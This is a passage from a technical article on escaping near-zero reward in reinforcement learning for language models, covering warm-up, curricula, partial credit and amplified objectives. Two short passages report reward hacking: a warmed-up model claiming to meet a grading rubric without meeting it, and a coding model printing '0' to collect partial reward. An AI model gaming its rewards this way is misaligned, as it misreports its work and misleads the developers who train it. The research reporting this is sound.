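| Supervised warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| On-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.632 | 0.673 | 0.634 |

The 3B model scored higher after supervised warm-up than after distillation, but it scored lower after reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison of checkpoints from this model, the two methods reached similar scores before reinforcement learning, but supervised warm-up left much lower entropy and led to smaller gains afterwards. Llama lost the most from supervised warm-up, finishing well below its score with direct reinforcement learning. The 7B model fits the pattern less well, since it gained about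 0.09 from either start and distillation was already ahead before reinforcement learning.

Lost variety may explain part of the difference, because GRPO has little to compare when a model always tries the same approach. Wang and colleagues caution, however, that entropy alone doesn't account for it. A model can have high entropy because it produces several good approaches or because it writes nonsense, and only the first is useful. The methods also differ in whose text the student trains on.

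Demonstrations can also pass on bad habits, which reinforcement learning then amplifies. On the science questions, the model with supervised warm-up increasingly claimed to have met the requirements instead of meeting them. After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses and 1.7% of the distilled model's. When the researchers told the grader to ignore these claims, the warmed-up model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled model's fell from 0.894 to 0.889. Both teachers had seen the rubric, so access to it can't fully explain the habit.

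Zeng and colleagues found another way that a good start can be misleading. On the customer-service tasks, they ran 300 steps of GRPO on three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Before GRPO, the original model succeeded on 47.8% of the tasks held out of training, and the version trained on expert demonstrations succeeded on 53.3%. During GRPO, the demonstration-trained version earned more reward on the training tasks, but its success on the held-out tasks fell back to the level of the original.

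The researchers suspect that the model had memorised patterns from the expert's solutions to the training tasks, and that GRPO, which used the same tasks, strengthened those patterns. The third version had trained on its own attempts. For each mistake, the expert explained what was wrong and gave a better action, and the model learned to write both. This version began at 60.3% and finished about 5 points ahead of the other two. The result comes from one model and a small set of held-out tasks, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Like the distillation study, though, it supports warm-up on the student's own text.

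### How much warm-up is enough

Li and colleagues list the right amount of warm-up as an open question, and the experimental results are mixed. On held-out health questions, longer supervised warm-up led to lower scores after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, but made less difference for the 3B model. Longer distillation did little harm to any of them. In *VisionThink*, 8,000 demonstrations gave better final results than 2,000 on some benchmarks and worse results on others. Jinnai stopped the fine-tuning early so that GRPO could shape the model's reasoning before it settled into imitating translated English.

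The share of mixed groups gives another reason to stop the warm-up early. With 32 rollouts per question, raising the success rate p from 0.001 to 0.1 increases that share from 3% to 97%. Raising p further to 0.5 adds only the last 3 percentage points, while every extra pass through the demonstrations may make the model's outputs less varied. If the warm-up is only meant to supply a training signal, it can stop once most questions produce an occasional success, which may be long before the model imitates the demonstrations well.

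A developer can check this by saving several checkpoints during the warm-up and starting a short reinforcement learning run from each. The comparison should use tasks that appear in neither the demonstrations nor the training questions. The customer-service model looked better than the original before GRPO and on its training reward, and only testing on held-out tasks showed that it had gained nothing.

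## Easier problems and partial credit when a prompted model never succeeds

A model can have complete instructions and a readable answer format and still never produce a correct answer. Demonstrations can help, but only if a person or a stronger model can already do the task. Without demonstrations, a developer can still train the model on easier problems or reward partly correct answers.

### A path through a star-shaped graph

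Prakash and Buvanesh studied such a case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, to find a path through a graph, a set of numbered points joined by links. The graph is star-shaped, with several branches running out from a central point. In their example, the centre is point 97, and the three branches are 97–124–199, 97–285–182 and 97–81–252. The model gets only a shuffled list of the six links. To get from 97 to 252, it has to answer 97, 81, 252.

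The prompt describes the input, names the start and the destination, asks for step-by-step reasoning and tells the model to put the path in a box. On graphs of this size, the untrained model answers correctly about 20% of the time, so it can evidently read the input and put its answer in the box.

The hard version has ten branches, each ten points long, counting the centre. The researchers never saw the model succeed on it. A model that picked a branch at random and copied it correctly would be right one time in ten, so this model must also have had trouble following a branch to its end, not just choosing the right one.

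Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model on each version with Dr. GRPO and three other methods meant to get more out of rare successes. The model learned the small version with all four methods. On the hard version it stayed at zero with all four, even though the researchers ran the two slowest methods about five times as long as the others.

### Why a finer signal did not help

One of the three, VinePPO, gives credit to individual steps instead of whole responses. It has the model finish a partial response several times (three in this experiment) and takes the average reward as the value of that partial response. Then

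credit for a step = value after the step − value before the step

If a step raises the share of successful continuations from one in three to two in three, its credit is 1/3. If no continuation succeeds, every value is zero, so every step gets zero credit. VinePPO then does much more sampling than GRPO and, like GRPO, gets no signal. On the small graph, where some continuations did succeed, VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO.

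Progress rewards use the same subtraction, but a different model, called the prover, writes the continuations. A capable prover can succeed where the model in training fails. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Between 50% and 60% of steps then received some credit, but the model in training still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too different from the model. A partial solution that only the prover can complete may not help the model in training.

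Best-of-N training rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage it to try different approaches. When every attempt fails, this objective can only push the model away from what it just wrote. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the responses again turned into repeated characters. A stronger penalty prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

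Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with competition mathematics in *POPE*. Training directly for pass@k made fewer hard problems solvable than ordinary training did. A bonus for more random token choices made training unstable and did not help solve more hard problems.

### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the data, mixing hard graphs with an equal number of easier ones.

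| Easier graphs in the mixture | What the model learned from them | Did it learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five points | Probably to follow a branch to its end, go back and try the next | Yes |
| Two branches of five points | To try two branches and then answer | No |
| Five branches of two points | To look up a link in the list | No |

In the two failed runs, the training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved only the easier half of the mixture. When a problem has only two branches, trying both is enough. When each branch has two points, counted as in the example, the correct path is just the two points already named in the prompt, so the model never needs to search.

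The graphs with five branches of five points were easy enough for the model to learn from the start, but they required the same procedure as the hard ones. The weaker prover had trained only on these easier graphs, yet it solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The stronger prover had trained on the successful mixture. Most of the ability therefore carried over from the easier graphs, and the model then solved enough hard graphs for training to reinforce those successes too.

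It would have been difficult to predict which size would work, but Prakash and Buvanesh found this unnecessary, because an equal mixture of all four kinds of graph also succeeded. The developer must still be able to produce problems of many sizes, and at least one size has to be suitable. A short program can easily generate graphs of different sizes. The researchers did not test the approach on mathematics or programming.

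### Why short examples matter

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analysed a similar task mathematically. The input lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, followed by a starting point on one of them. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if that end belongs to the chain it started on, and 0 otherwise. Examples that start near the end of a chain take only a few steps.

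Their model is a heavily simplified transformer, the type of network used in language models. It has one layer, and training changes only its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. Training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. At the start, the model is somewhat more likely to step forward along a chain than backward, and it sometimes switches to the other chain.

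The proof depends on the model sometimes jumping to a distant point instead of a neighbouring one. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so its reward is random. Only rollouts without a jump provide evidence that stepping forward is better, and these become exponentially rarer as the distance to the end grows.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model jumps with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise moves forward. From two steps away, it reaches the correct end 82% of the time, and reducing the jump probability to 0.19 raises this to 82.8%. From 30 steps away, the same reduction raises the success rate only from 50.06% to 50.09%, so the long example provides almost no training signal in favor of the better model.

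Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share c of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε in a time that grows no faster than n²/(cε²). It learns this for every starting point, including those further from the end than any in training. They also prove that if every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. The first result also assumes that no examples have intermediate length, but the researchers think this is only an artefact of the proof, since such examples did no harm in their experiments.

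This is a different failure from the one on star graphs. A model that guesses between two ends is right half the time, so nearly every group is mixed, and the run has a warm start by the usual definition. The model still doesn't improve, because a correct answer gives almost no information about how the model reached it. When lucky guesses are common, a good initial reward doesn't guarantee that the model can learn from it.

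The researchers also trained two ordinary language models on systems of equations with 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1. The test problems required a chain of 14 dependent calculations. The table shows the percentage of these problems that each model solved after training.

| Length of the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 steps only | 52.9 | 50.2 |
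| 1 to 14 steps | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 1 to 9 steps | 91.6 | 98.6 |

Training only on problems as hard as the test left both models near the 50% that guessing would achieve. Replacing all of those problems with shorter ones worked far better, though training on very short problems alone also failed. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen scored 96.8% after training on three lengths that included short problems but 52.9% after training on three long lengths.

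### When easier problems get in the way

On competition mathematics, adding easier problems to the training set can lower a model's final performance on hard ones. Qu and colleagues collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. They trained the model on 256 of them, either alone or together with 256 easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but its performance then levelled off below that of the run that used only hard ones. Adding easier problems that the model solved about 60% of the time gave an even worse result.

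The researchers also trained on two problems, one hard and one easy. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one. An easy problem with similar wording interfered much less, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it made learning slightly faster or slower than training on the hard problem alone.

Qu and colleagues blame interference between problems. Because the gradient for a problem is proportional to its success probability, the problems a model can already solve dominate the updates. This does no harm if all the problems need the same procedure, as with star graphs of different sizes. But two competition math problems may have nothing in common beyond the subject, and then getting better at one can make the model worse at the other.

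Their own remedy made the hard problems easier by giving the model the beginning of a human-written solution and telling it to continue from there. They used the shortest opening that led to at least one success, and included this help in half of the training inputs. The model learned to solve more of the hard problems without help, and its pass@8 on them was about 13% higher than with any of the mixtures.

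The wording of the instruction affected how much the model learned. By default, the model could go back over the steps it had been given. When the researchers told it not to repeat or refer to them, it did better on problems that came with steps but worse on problems that didn't. Reworking the given steps probably taught the model to produce similar ones itself.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* refines the method by adjusting the length of the opening until about half of the rollouts succeed. Both methods need a correct solution to every hard problem, though the model is never trained to imitate it. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model has failed 64 times and rewrites them to make the answer less open-ended. This requires the correct answer and a sensible way to restate the question. If there are no suitable problems, a developer can train a second model to write them. *Breaking the Solver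 Bottleneck* (2026) does this for mathematics, code puzzles and software bugs, aiming for valid tasks that the first model solves only some of the time.

### Credit for each passed test

Programming problems offer another option, partial credit, because a checker usually runs a program on several tests and can give credit for each one it passes. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit to train a model on problems it had never solved. They based the problems on Manufactoria, an online game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for these factories, so no model could have learned it in pretraining. The prompt explains the whole language and includes an example.

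In one family of problems, the program has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every problem in this family in 128 attempts at each. One of its failed designs accepts a robot only if the sequence comes at the start of the tape. Suppose a program with this flaw faces ten tests and fails only the three where the sequence is in the middle of the tape. An all-or-nothing reward gives it 0, the same as a program that doesn't run, while credit for each test gives it 0.7.

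The training had two stages:

1. For about 100 updates, the reward was the share of tests passed. This share rose at first and then levelled off, while fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
2. The researchers then switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 for anything else. For about 450 updates, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

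The final model solved all the problems in the test set. Without the first stage, the all-or-nothing reward taught it nothing.

Each update used 768 rollouts, so at a success rate of one in 10,000, a fully correct program would appear about once every 13 updates, which is enough for GRPO to begin learning. The long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise is also consistent with success growing in proportion to p². The wait took a lot of compute, since a thousand updates ran for about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model from Nvidia.

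The method failed on a harder family of problems, in which the program has to put a sequence at the front of the tape. The language can only remove colours from the front and add them at the back, so the program has to move everything already on the tape from the front to the back. The share of tests passed rose a little during the first stage, but no program passed all of them. Partial credit helps only if improving a partly correct program eventually leads to a fully correct one.

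Sun and colleagues also tried easier problems instead of partial credit. After some basic exercises, the model practised on one of two families of problems of similar difficulty before moving on to the original problems. It mastered the original problems almost completely after practising matching patterns on the tape, but its success rate stayed low after practising reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. As with the star graphs, the easier problems helped only when they required the same procedure as the hard ones. Developers need less insight to use partial credit, which any problem with several tests already provides.

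### A curriculum with a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues combined easier problems with a small number of demonstrations. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find the unsolved ones. In each of three rounds, they sorted the problems into five groups, from those the model solved at the first attempt to those it never solved. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions by a teacher model, all for problems near or beyond the limit of what the student could solve. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems with a range of difficulties, including enough solvable ones.

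Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues also counted the test problems that each original model had failed in all 256 attempts. There were 538 across the five models, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed 38 problems that the original models had solved.

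These counts are imprecise. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper reports 86 unsolved problems, but its accuracy figures imply 53. Some of the changes could also be luck, since a model that rarely solves a problem may succeed in one set of 256 attempts and fail in the next. The rise in average pass@256 is better evidence because it covers every test problem.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of problems, because the ordinary runs had neither the curriculum nor the teacher's solutions. It also wasn't a cold start for most of the training data. For the three Qwen models with published counts, only 3% to 6% of the 1,948 training problems were unsolved at the start.

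The curriculum relies on computation more than on an understanding of the task. Sorting the problems can take up to 1.5 million responses per round, because Cai and colleagues repeated the sampling three times. But the curriculum still needs a teacher that can write useful solutions to problems the model can't solve.

### When partial credit rewards the wrong thing

Partial credit can teach a model to earn the partial reward without solving the problem. In *Agnostics* (2025), a paper on training models to write code in many programming languages, researchers trained Qwen3-4B to solve contest problems in Lua. They gave a reward of 0.2 to a program that ran without an error but printed the wrong output, and 1 to a program that passed every test. The model often wrote what it called a draft, a program that ignored the problem and printed something like "0". It produced fully correct programs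 less often than the comparison model on two sets of Lua problems, and much less often on one of them.

A reward of 0.2 is enough to do this because it has as much effect as a full reward in any group without a correct program, and in a cold start most groups have none. A small bonus for good formatting works the same way. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one, so a developer who plots the two separately can spot the problem early. Sun and colleagues switched to an all-or-nothing reward, which removes the incentive to keep printing "0".

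Counting tests is safer than rewarding any program that runs, but it has a similar weakness. If nine of ten tests check simple inputs and one checks the difficult case, a program that ignores the difficult case earns 0.9. In Manufactoria, a program that rejects every tape would pass every test where rejection is correct. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that weighting all tests equally misdirects training because tests differ in difficulty, and proposes weighting them by difficulty instead.

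Even accurate partial credit can hold a model back. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes an experiment in which each output had to satisfy two constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the output met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases, the model learned both with partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A developer can't tell which reward will work just from knowing that one constraint is easier.

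Mathematics problems don't come with tests for each step, so partial credit requires another way to judge the reasoning. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a language model with 27 billion parameters as a judge to find the step where a failed solution goes wrong. A wrong answer earns up to 0.5, depending on how far the solution got before that step. The model in training had failed all eight attempts at 823 of the 5,584 training problems, but the judge could still rank those attempts. The judge makes mistakes, though, and sometimes finds no error in a failed solution. A version of the reward that never uses the correct answers worked as well as checking the final answer on the full set of problems, but it was weaker on the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed.

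## Training objectives that learn from near-zero success

A developer who knows the right answers can keep the original questions and standard of success and instead change the training objective, the quantity that training improves. Training on log-likelihood escapes a cold start far faster than training on expected reward, but the usual way to do it, supervised fine-tuning, needs worked solutions. Amplified updates let Lin and Ie's three models learn from bare questions, and the method behind these updates needs only the final answers.

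### One formula for both objectives

A loss is a quantity that training lowers. For a question with success probability p, Lin and Ie's family of losses is

loss = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

where q is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses. At q = 0 the loss is 1 − p, so lowering it raises the expected reward. At q = 1 the formula becomes 0/0, but as q approaches 1 the loss approaches −log p, so lowering it raises the log-likelihood. Lin and Ie point out that Zhang and Sabuncu used essentially the same formula in 2018 to train classifiers on data with wrong labels. In their own version, p is the total probability of reaching the answer through any chain of reasoning the model might write.

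The derivative of p^(1−q) is (1 − q) × p^(−q). The factor 1 − q cancels, so the derivative of the loss with respect to p is −p^(−q). Training moves against the gradient of the loss, which by the chain rule gives

update = p^(−q) × (gradient of p)

The gradient of p is p × s, where s is the score, so the same update equals p^(1−q) × s. For a single question, q changes the length of the update but not its direction.

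The table shows the extra weight p^(−q) at p = 10^-9 and how long p takes to rise from there to 0.5. The times are calculated for a score of fixed length, in the same arbitrary units as the earlier escape times.

| q | Extra weight | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 billion |
| 0.25 | 178 | 7.5 million |
| 0.5 | 32,000 | 63,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 million | 710 |
| 0.85 | 45 million | 140 |
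| 1 | 1 billion | 20 |

Most of the benefit comes well before q = 1. At q = 0.75, the wait is 35 times as long as with log-likelihood but less than a millionth as long as with expected reward.

### Why a larger learning rate is no substitute

The learning rate multiplies every question's update by the same number. Raising it by a factor of 5.6 million would help a question with p = 10^-9, but it would also multiply the update from a question the model already gets right half the time by 5.6 million. At q = 0.75, the loss multiplies the update by 5.6 million when p is 10^-9, by 178 when p is 0.001, and by only 1.7 when p is 0.5. In preliminary runs, the small Qwen model was already unstable above the learning rate that Lin and Ie chose, so there was little room to raise it.

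Their optimizer, AdamW, enlarges small gradients because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. But it works on the gradient of the whole batch, so it can't increase a hard question's share of that gradient. Suppose one question in a batch has p = 0.01 and the others have p = 10^-9, with scores of equal length. The easier question contributes ten million times as much as each of the others at q = 0, and 56 times as much at q = 0.75.

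If all the questions were equally hard, AdamW could in principle make up much of the difference. But it would also amplify the sampling noise, and a small constant in its formula limits how much it can enlarge a very small gradient.

### How GARL estimates the update

Gradient-Amplified RL (GARL) trains on this loss, using an estimate of p from sampled reasoning. For each question, the training program does the following:

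1. It has the model write 32 chains of reasoning, or 16 for the 8B model.
2. It appends the reference answer to each chain and calculates w, the probability that the model would have written exactly that text next.
3. It averages the 32 values of w to estimate p.
4. It divides each w by that average raised to the power q, which supplies the extra weight.
5. It updates the model in two ways. Chains that made the reference answer unusually likely become more likely themselves, and the other chains become less likely. The reference answer also becomes more likely after each chain, especially after chains with a high w.

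The program also divides the whole update by 32^q (about 13 when q = 0.75) so that no single chain can have an enormous effect.

Suppose the model writes four chains for the pencil question. One reaches the correct answer, 84, and the other three are wrong. Even after the correct chain, the model is very unlikely to write 84 between answer tags, because it has not been told to. The last two columns show how strongly the update pushes on each chain before the final division.

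| Chain | w | Weight at q = 0 | Weight at q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 84 | 3.7 × 10^-9 | +3.6 × 10^-9 | +0.018 |
| Each of the other three | 0.1 × 10^-9 | −1.2 × 10^-9 | −0.005 |

GRPO would have sampled an answer after each chain, found no match and learned nothing. GARL instead scores the known answer directly, so it can identify the best chain even if the model would need a billion attempts to write that answer in the right form.

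The appended text is the exact string that the strict reward requires, including the answer tags, so the second part of the update trains the model to write that string, much as supervised fine-tuning would. This is how GARL's objective can replace a prompt that instructs the model to use the tags.

### Why scoring the answer is not enough

At q = 0, GARL is the unamplified method that left all three models at zero.

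That version is essentially VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. They designed it for subjects such as law and chemistry, where a simple program often can't tell whether two answers mean the same thing. They proved that when only one answer string counts as correct, VeriFree has the same average update as a 0/1 reward, and that the update varies no more from sample to sample. Lower variance makes the estimate more reliable but doesn't make the average update larger.

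VeriFree worked well in its own tests because those runs started warm. The researchers prompted the model for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer between tags, and kept only questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens. Their 8B base model already scored 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. VeriFree raised this to 67.2%, slightly above the 65.9% from training with a separate model as the judge.

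### Learning from bare questions

Lin and Ie's three models needed different amounts of amplification. The small Qwen model learned nothing at q = 0.5 or below but learned all three question sets at 0.75. The 8B model failed at 0.75 but succeeded at 0.85. Gemma failed at 0.25, learned FinQA and HotPotQA at 0.5, and needed 0.75 for MuSiQue.

The escape times predict this kind of threshold. The number of updates is limited, so a model that starts with a lower p needs a higher q to escape in time. The 8B model's higher threshold also fits its failure with instructions, when it never wrote the exact string that the strict reward required. But the tested values are far apart, so the small model's true threshold could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75.

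The table compares GARL on bare questions with GRPO on prompted ones, using the lenient reward that worked best for GRPO in most cases. The first number in each cell is the percentage of single attempts that were correct, and the second is pass@16.

| Model and training | FinQA | HotPotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, GARL, q = 0.75 | 30.5 / 61.5 | 53.4 / 74.6 | 27.5 / 58.3 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, prompted GRPO | 30.1 / 57.9 | 53.2 / 67.7 | 28.9 / 51.7 |
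| Qwen 3 8B, GARL, q = 0.85 | 45.0 / 75.2 | 64.8 / 81.5 | 58.7 / 78.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B, prompted GRPO | 46.9 / 59.7 | 63.9 / 69.1 | 57.3 / 71.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, GARL, q = 0.75 | 45.2 / 69.8 | 65.5 / 80.1 | 50.6 / 76.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, prompted GRPO | 19.5 / 26.2 | 64.2 / 69.3 | 43.0 / 65.5 |

The two Qwen models did about equally well on single attempts with either method. With Gemma, the 26-point lead over GRPO on FinQA comes from one run of each method, and GRPO scored so low that something else may have gone wrong in its run.

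GARL's advantage in pass@16 is much more consistent, probably in part because of the shape of the loss. Suppose one model always solves the first of two questions and never the second, while another solves each half the time. At q = 0 their average losses are equal. At q = 0.75 the first model's loss is 2.0 and the second's is 0.64, so training favours solving every question some of the time over always solving only a few.

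The highest q was usually not the best. At q = 1, the small model's single-attempt accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower than at q = 0.75. One cause is error in the estimate of p. If only one chain in a thousand makes the answer reasonably likely, most groups of 32 will contain no such chain. GARL will then divide by the tiny average of the poor chains and magnify trivial differences between them. Lin and Ie show that this error grows as q rises and p falls.

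Training on log-likelihood also tends to leave a model's probability spread over several plausible answers, which lowers accuracy when the model samples just one. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 3B Llama model with the log-probability of the reference answer on MATH problems. When the model always picked its most likely token, it scored 43.3%, about the same as the 42.7% from training with a 0/1 reward. When it sampled its tokens, it scored 34.7%, compared with 41.4% for the 0/1 reward.

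A run could still collapse after escaping the cold start. With q = 0.75, Gemma scored 58.1% on MuSiQue after 250 updates, measured on the most common of 16 answers, then fell to 0.3% within the next 50 updates. Lin and Ie restarted training from update 250 three times, with the questions in a different order, and none of those runs collapsed. The reported scores come from the best checkpoint, so they don't reflect the collapse.

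### The cost of wrong answers

The training program can't distinguish a wrong reference answer from a hard question, because the model gives the reference answer a low probability in both cases. Amplification therefore also increases the effect of mistakes in the data.

The update for a reference answer with probability p is p^(1−q) times as long as the answer's score. Suppose a model gives a correct reference answer a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one a probability of 10^-6, and their scores have equal length. The update toward the wrong answer is then as large as the update toward the correct one at q = 1, but only 4% as large at q = 0.75 and negligible at q = 0.

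Lin and Ie tested this by replacing the answers to 20% of the FinQA training questions with random answers from other questions. The small Qwen model again started from bare questions.

| | q = 1, clean | q = 1, 20% wrong | q = 0.75, clean | q = 0.75, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.9 | 15.6 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| pass@16 | 58.7 | 51.4 | 61.5 | 61.3 |

At q = 1, the wrong answers reduce accuracy by 6 to 7 points, more than a quarter of the single-attempt accuracy. At q = 0.75, they reduce it by less than a point. Each setting was run only once with wrong answers, so the smaller drop could easily be noise, but the difference between the two settings is large.

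The random answers were probably easy to avoid learning, since they had nothing to do with the question. Real mistakes, such as a percentage with the wrong sign, often have a p that isn't especially small, so a lower q would give less protection against them than against random answers.

### What happens when the instructions return

With instructions, p starts higher, so the amplification should matter less. On FinQA, it made almost no difference. The small Qwen model scored 32.0% at q = 0 and 29.6% at q = 0.75, and training was stable at every tested value.

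On HotPotQA and MuSiQue, GARL at q = 0 barely improved on the untrained model. This fits the earlier evidence that the instructions hardly produced a warm start under exact matching. GRPO with the strict reward did learn from the same inputs, perhaps because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight.

At q = 0.25 and 0.75, GARL learned both sets at first and then broke down at the default learning rate. On HotPotQA at q = 0.25, validation accuracy on the most common of 16 answers peaked at 30.6% after 50 updates and fell to zero by update 150. At q = 0.75, the gradient grew about 70-fold and then almost vanished, while responses lengthened to around 2,700 tokens. The instructions that make GRPO possible made GARL worse at this learning rate. The best checkpoint from the q = 0.75 run scored 39.0% on single attempts, compared with 53.4% for the same model trained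 without instructions.

At a fifth of the learning rate, GARL trained for two passes over the questions without collapsing in any of three runs on either set. Its accuracy on the most common of 16 answers was 48.5% on HotPotQA and 23.0% on MuSiQue, close to the 51.6% and 23.4% that strict-reward GRPO reached at its own best rate. But when Lin and Ie doubled the length of training on HotPotQA, both runs collapsed near the end, so the lower rate had only delayed the collapse.

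They also tested a variant called Posterior-Attenuated Fine-Tuning (PAFT), which uses the other form of the update, p^(1−q) × s. Like GARL, PAFT samples and scores 32 chains. It then draws 32 times from that pool, choosing each chain with probability proportional to its w, so the draws favor good chains and may repeat them. It runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the drawn chains with the reference answer attached, and multiplies the update by the average w raised to the power 1 − q. The update is the same as GARL's on average, with more random variation but no negative weights.

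PAFT learned quickly, but its accuracy then slowly declined. On HotPotQA at q = 0.75, its validation accuracy reached 53.3% after 50 updates, when GRPO with the strict reward was at about 30%. It peaked at 55.0%, fell to 38.7% and finished at 47.7%. On MuSiQue, it fell from 25.1% to 14.7% before partly recovering. Even at their best checkpoints, the PAFT runs scored below strict-reward GRPO on both datasets.

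The decline happens because w is high whenever the chain states the answer, whether or not the reasoning is good. Over the HotPotQA run, the typical chain grew from 310 tokens to about 2,800, and by the end it mentioned the answer 50 times on average. Most of its sentences repeated earlier ones. When Lin and Ie gave zero weight to chains that reached the length limit, the late decline mostly disappeared, but the peak was no higher.

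They did not try PAFT on bare questions. They expected its near-zero multiplier to suppress learning and its samples to keep repeating the same few chains. Only the repetition would distinguish PAFT from GARL, since they prove that GARL's update is just as small on average.

### MaxRL and questions without a success

In February 2026, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, proposed another route from expected reward towards log-likelihood. Their method, MaxRL, starts from the series

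log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives expected reward, and keeping them all gives log-likelihood. MaxRL keeps as many terms as the number of rollouts allows, so sampling more rollouts improves the objective itself as well as the estimate.

In practice this takes one small change to GRPO, which is to divide by the average reward instead of the standard deviation:

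advantage_i = (r_i − mean) / mean

A single success among 32 rollouts then has an advantage of 31, compared with 5.6 under GRPO. If no rollout succeeds, the update is zero.

The table shows the extra weight each objective gives to a question, relative to expected reward.

| p | MaxRL, 32 rollouts | GARL, q = 0.75 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 32 | 100 |
| 10^-9 | 31 | 5.6 million | 1 billion |

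MaxRL and GARL treat a question almost alike at p = 0.01 but very differently at p = 10^-9, because MaxRL's extra weight can never exceed the number of rollouts. That weight is also an average over many groups, nearly all of which contribute nothing.

MaxRL therefore makes better use of rare successes, and it performs well when there are some to learn from. Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts, and its pass@k was higher than that of both the GRPO model and the untrained model in seven of the eight comparisons. During training, it also found at least one correct solution for a larger share of the problems than GRPO did.

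In a test on mazes, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than a version of expected-reward training with 128. But the researchers had first given the model brief supervised training so that it would solve some mazes, and MaxRL needed this kind of warm start just as GRPO did.

It does have the practical advantage over GARL of needing only a checker. It can learn from any correct response, however phrased, and from problems with no single reference answer, such as programming tasks.

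### Short answers and a missing comparison

GARL needs a short, known answer. Suppose a reference proof is 200 tokens long and the model predicts it quite well, giving each token a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole proof is still only about 10^-60. At q = 0.75 the update is 10^-15 times the score, so amplification that easily handles a short numeric answer between two tags is useless for the proof. Only q = 1 removes this factor.

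Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested that end of the range on long proofs and general instructions. Rewarding the plain probability of the reference text did not improve the proofs. Rewarding its log-probability worked, but only as well as supervised fine-tuning on the text with no reasoning. The models had almost stopped reasoning, and on proofs the Llama model's chains shrank from 474 tokens to 9. The researchers mention that an earlier group beat supervised fine-tuning with a similar reward after training for about ten times as long.

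Scoring one exact string also ignores other correct ways to write the answer. When Zhou and colleagues gave VeriFree several equivalent answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy improved slightly.

Most of the evidence for GARL comes from single runs. Lin and Ie repeated the bare-question experiment three times only for the small Qwen model at q = 0.75, where the results varied little. Each threshold for the 8B model and Gemma depends on one run per setting, which is weak evidence because some of the later collapses were unpredictable.

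They also didn't compare GARL with supervised warm-up, because they were interested in tasks for which nobody has written worked solutions. But a warm-up doesn't require worked solutions. A developer could let the model write its own chains of reasoning and fine-tune it only on the reference answer that follows, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues did in one of their experiments on long answers. On Lin and Ie's bare questions, a few such updates might teach the model to use the answer tags, and training could then continue with ordinary GRPO. If that worked, GARL's main contribution at the start of the run would be teaching the answer format, which a one-sentence instruction could do with much less computation.

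## What familiarity with a task changes about the gains

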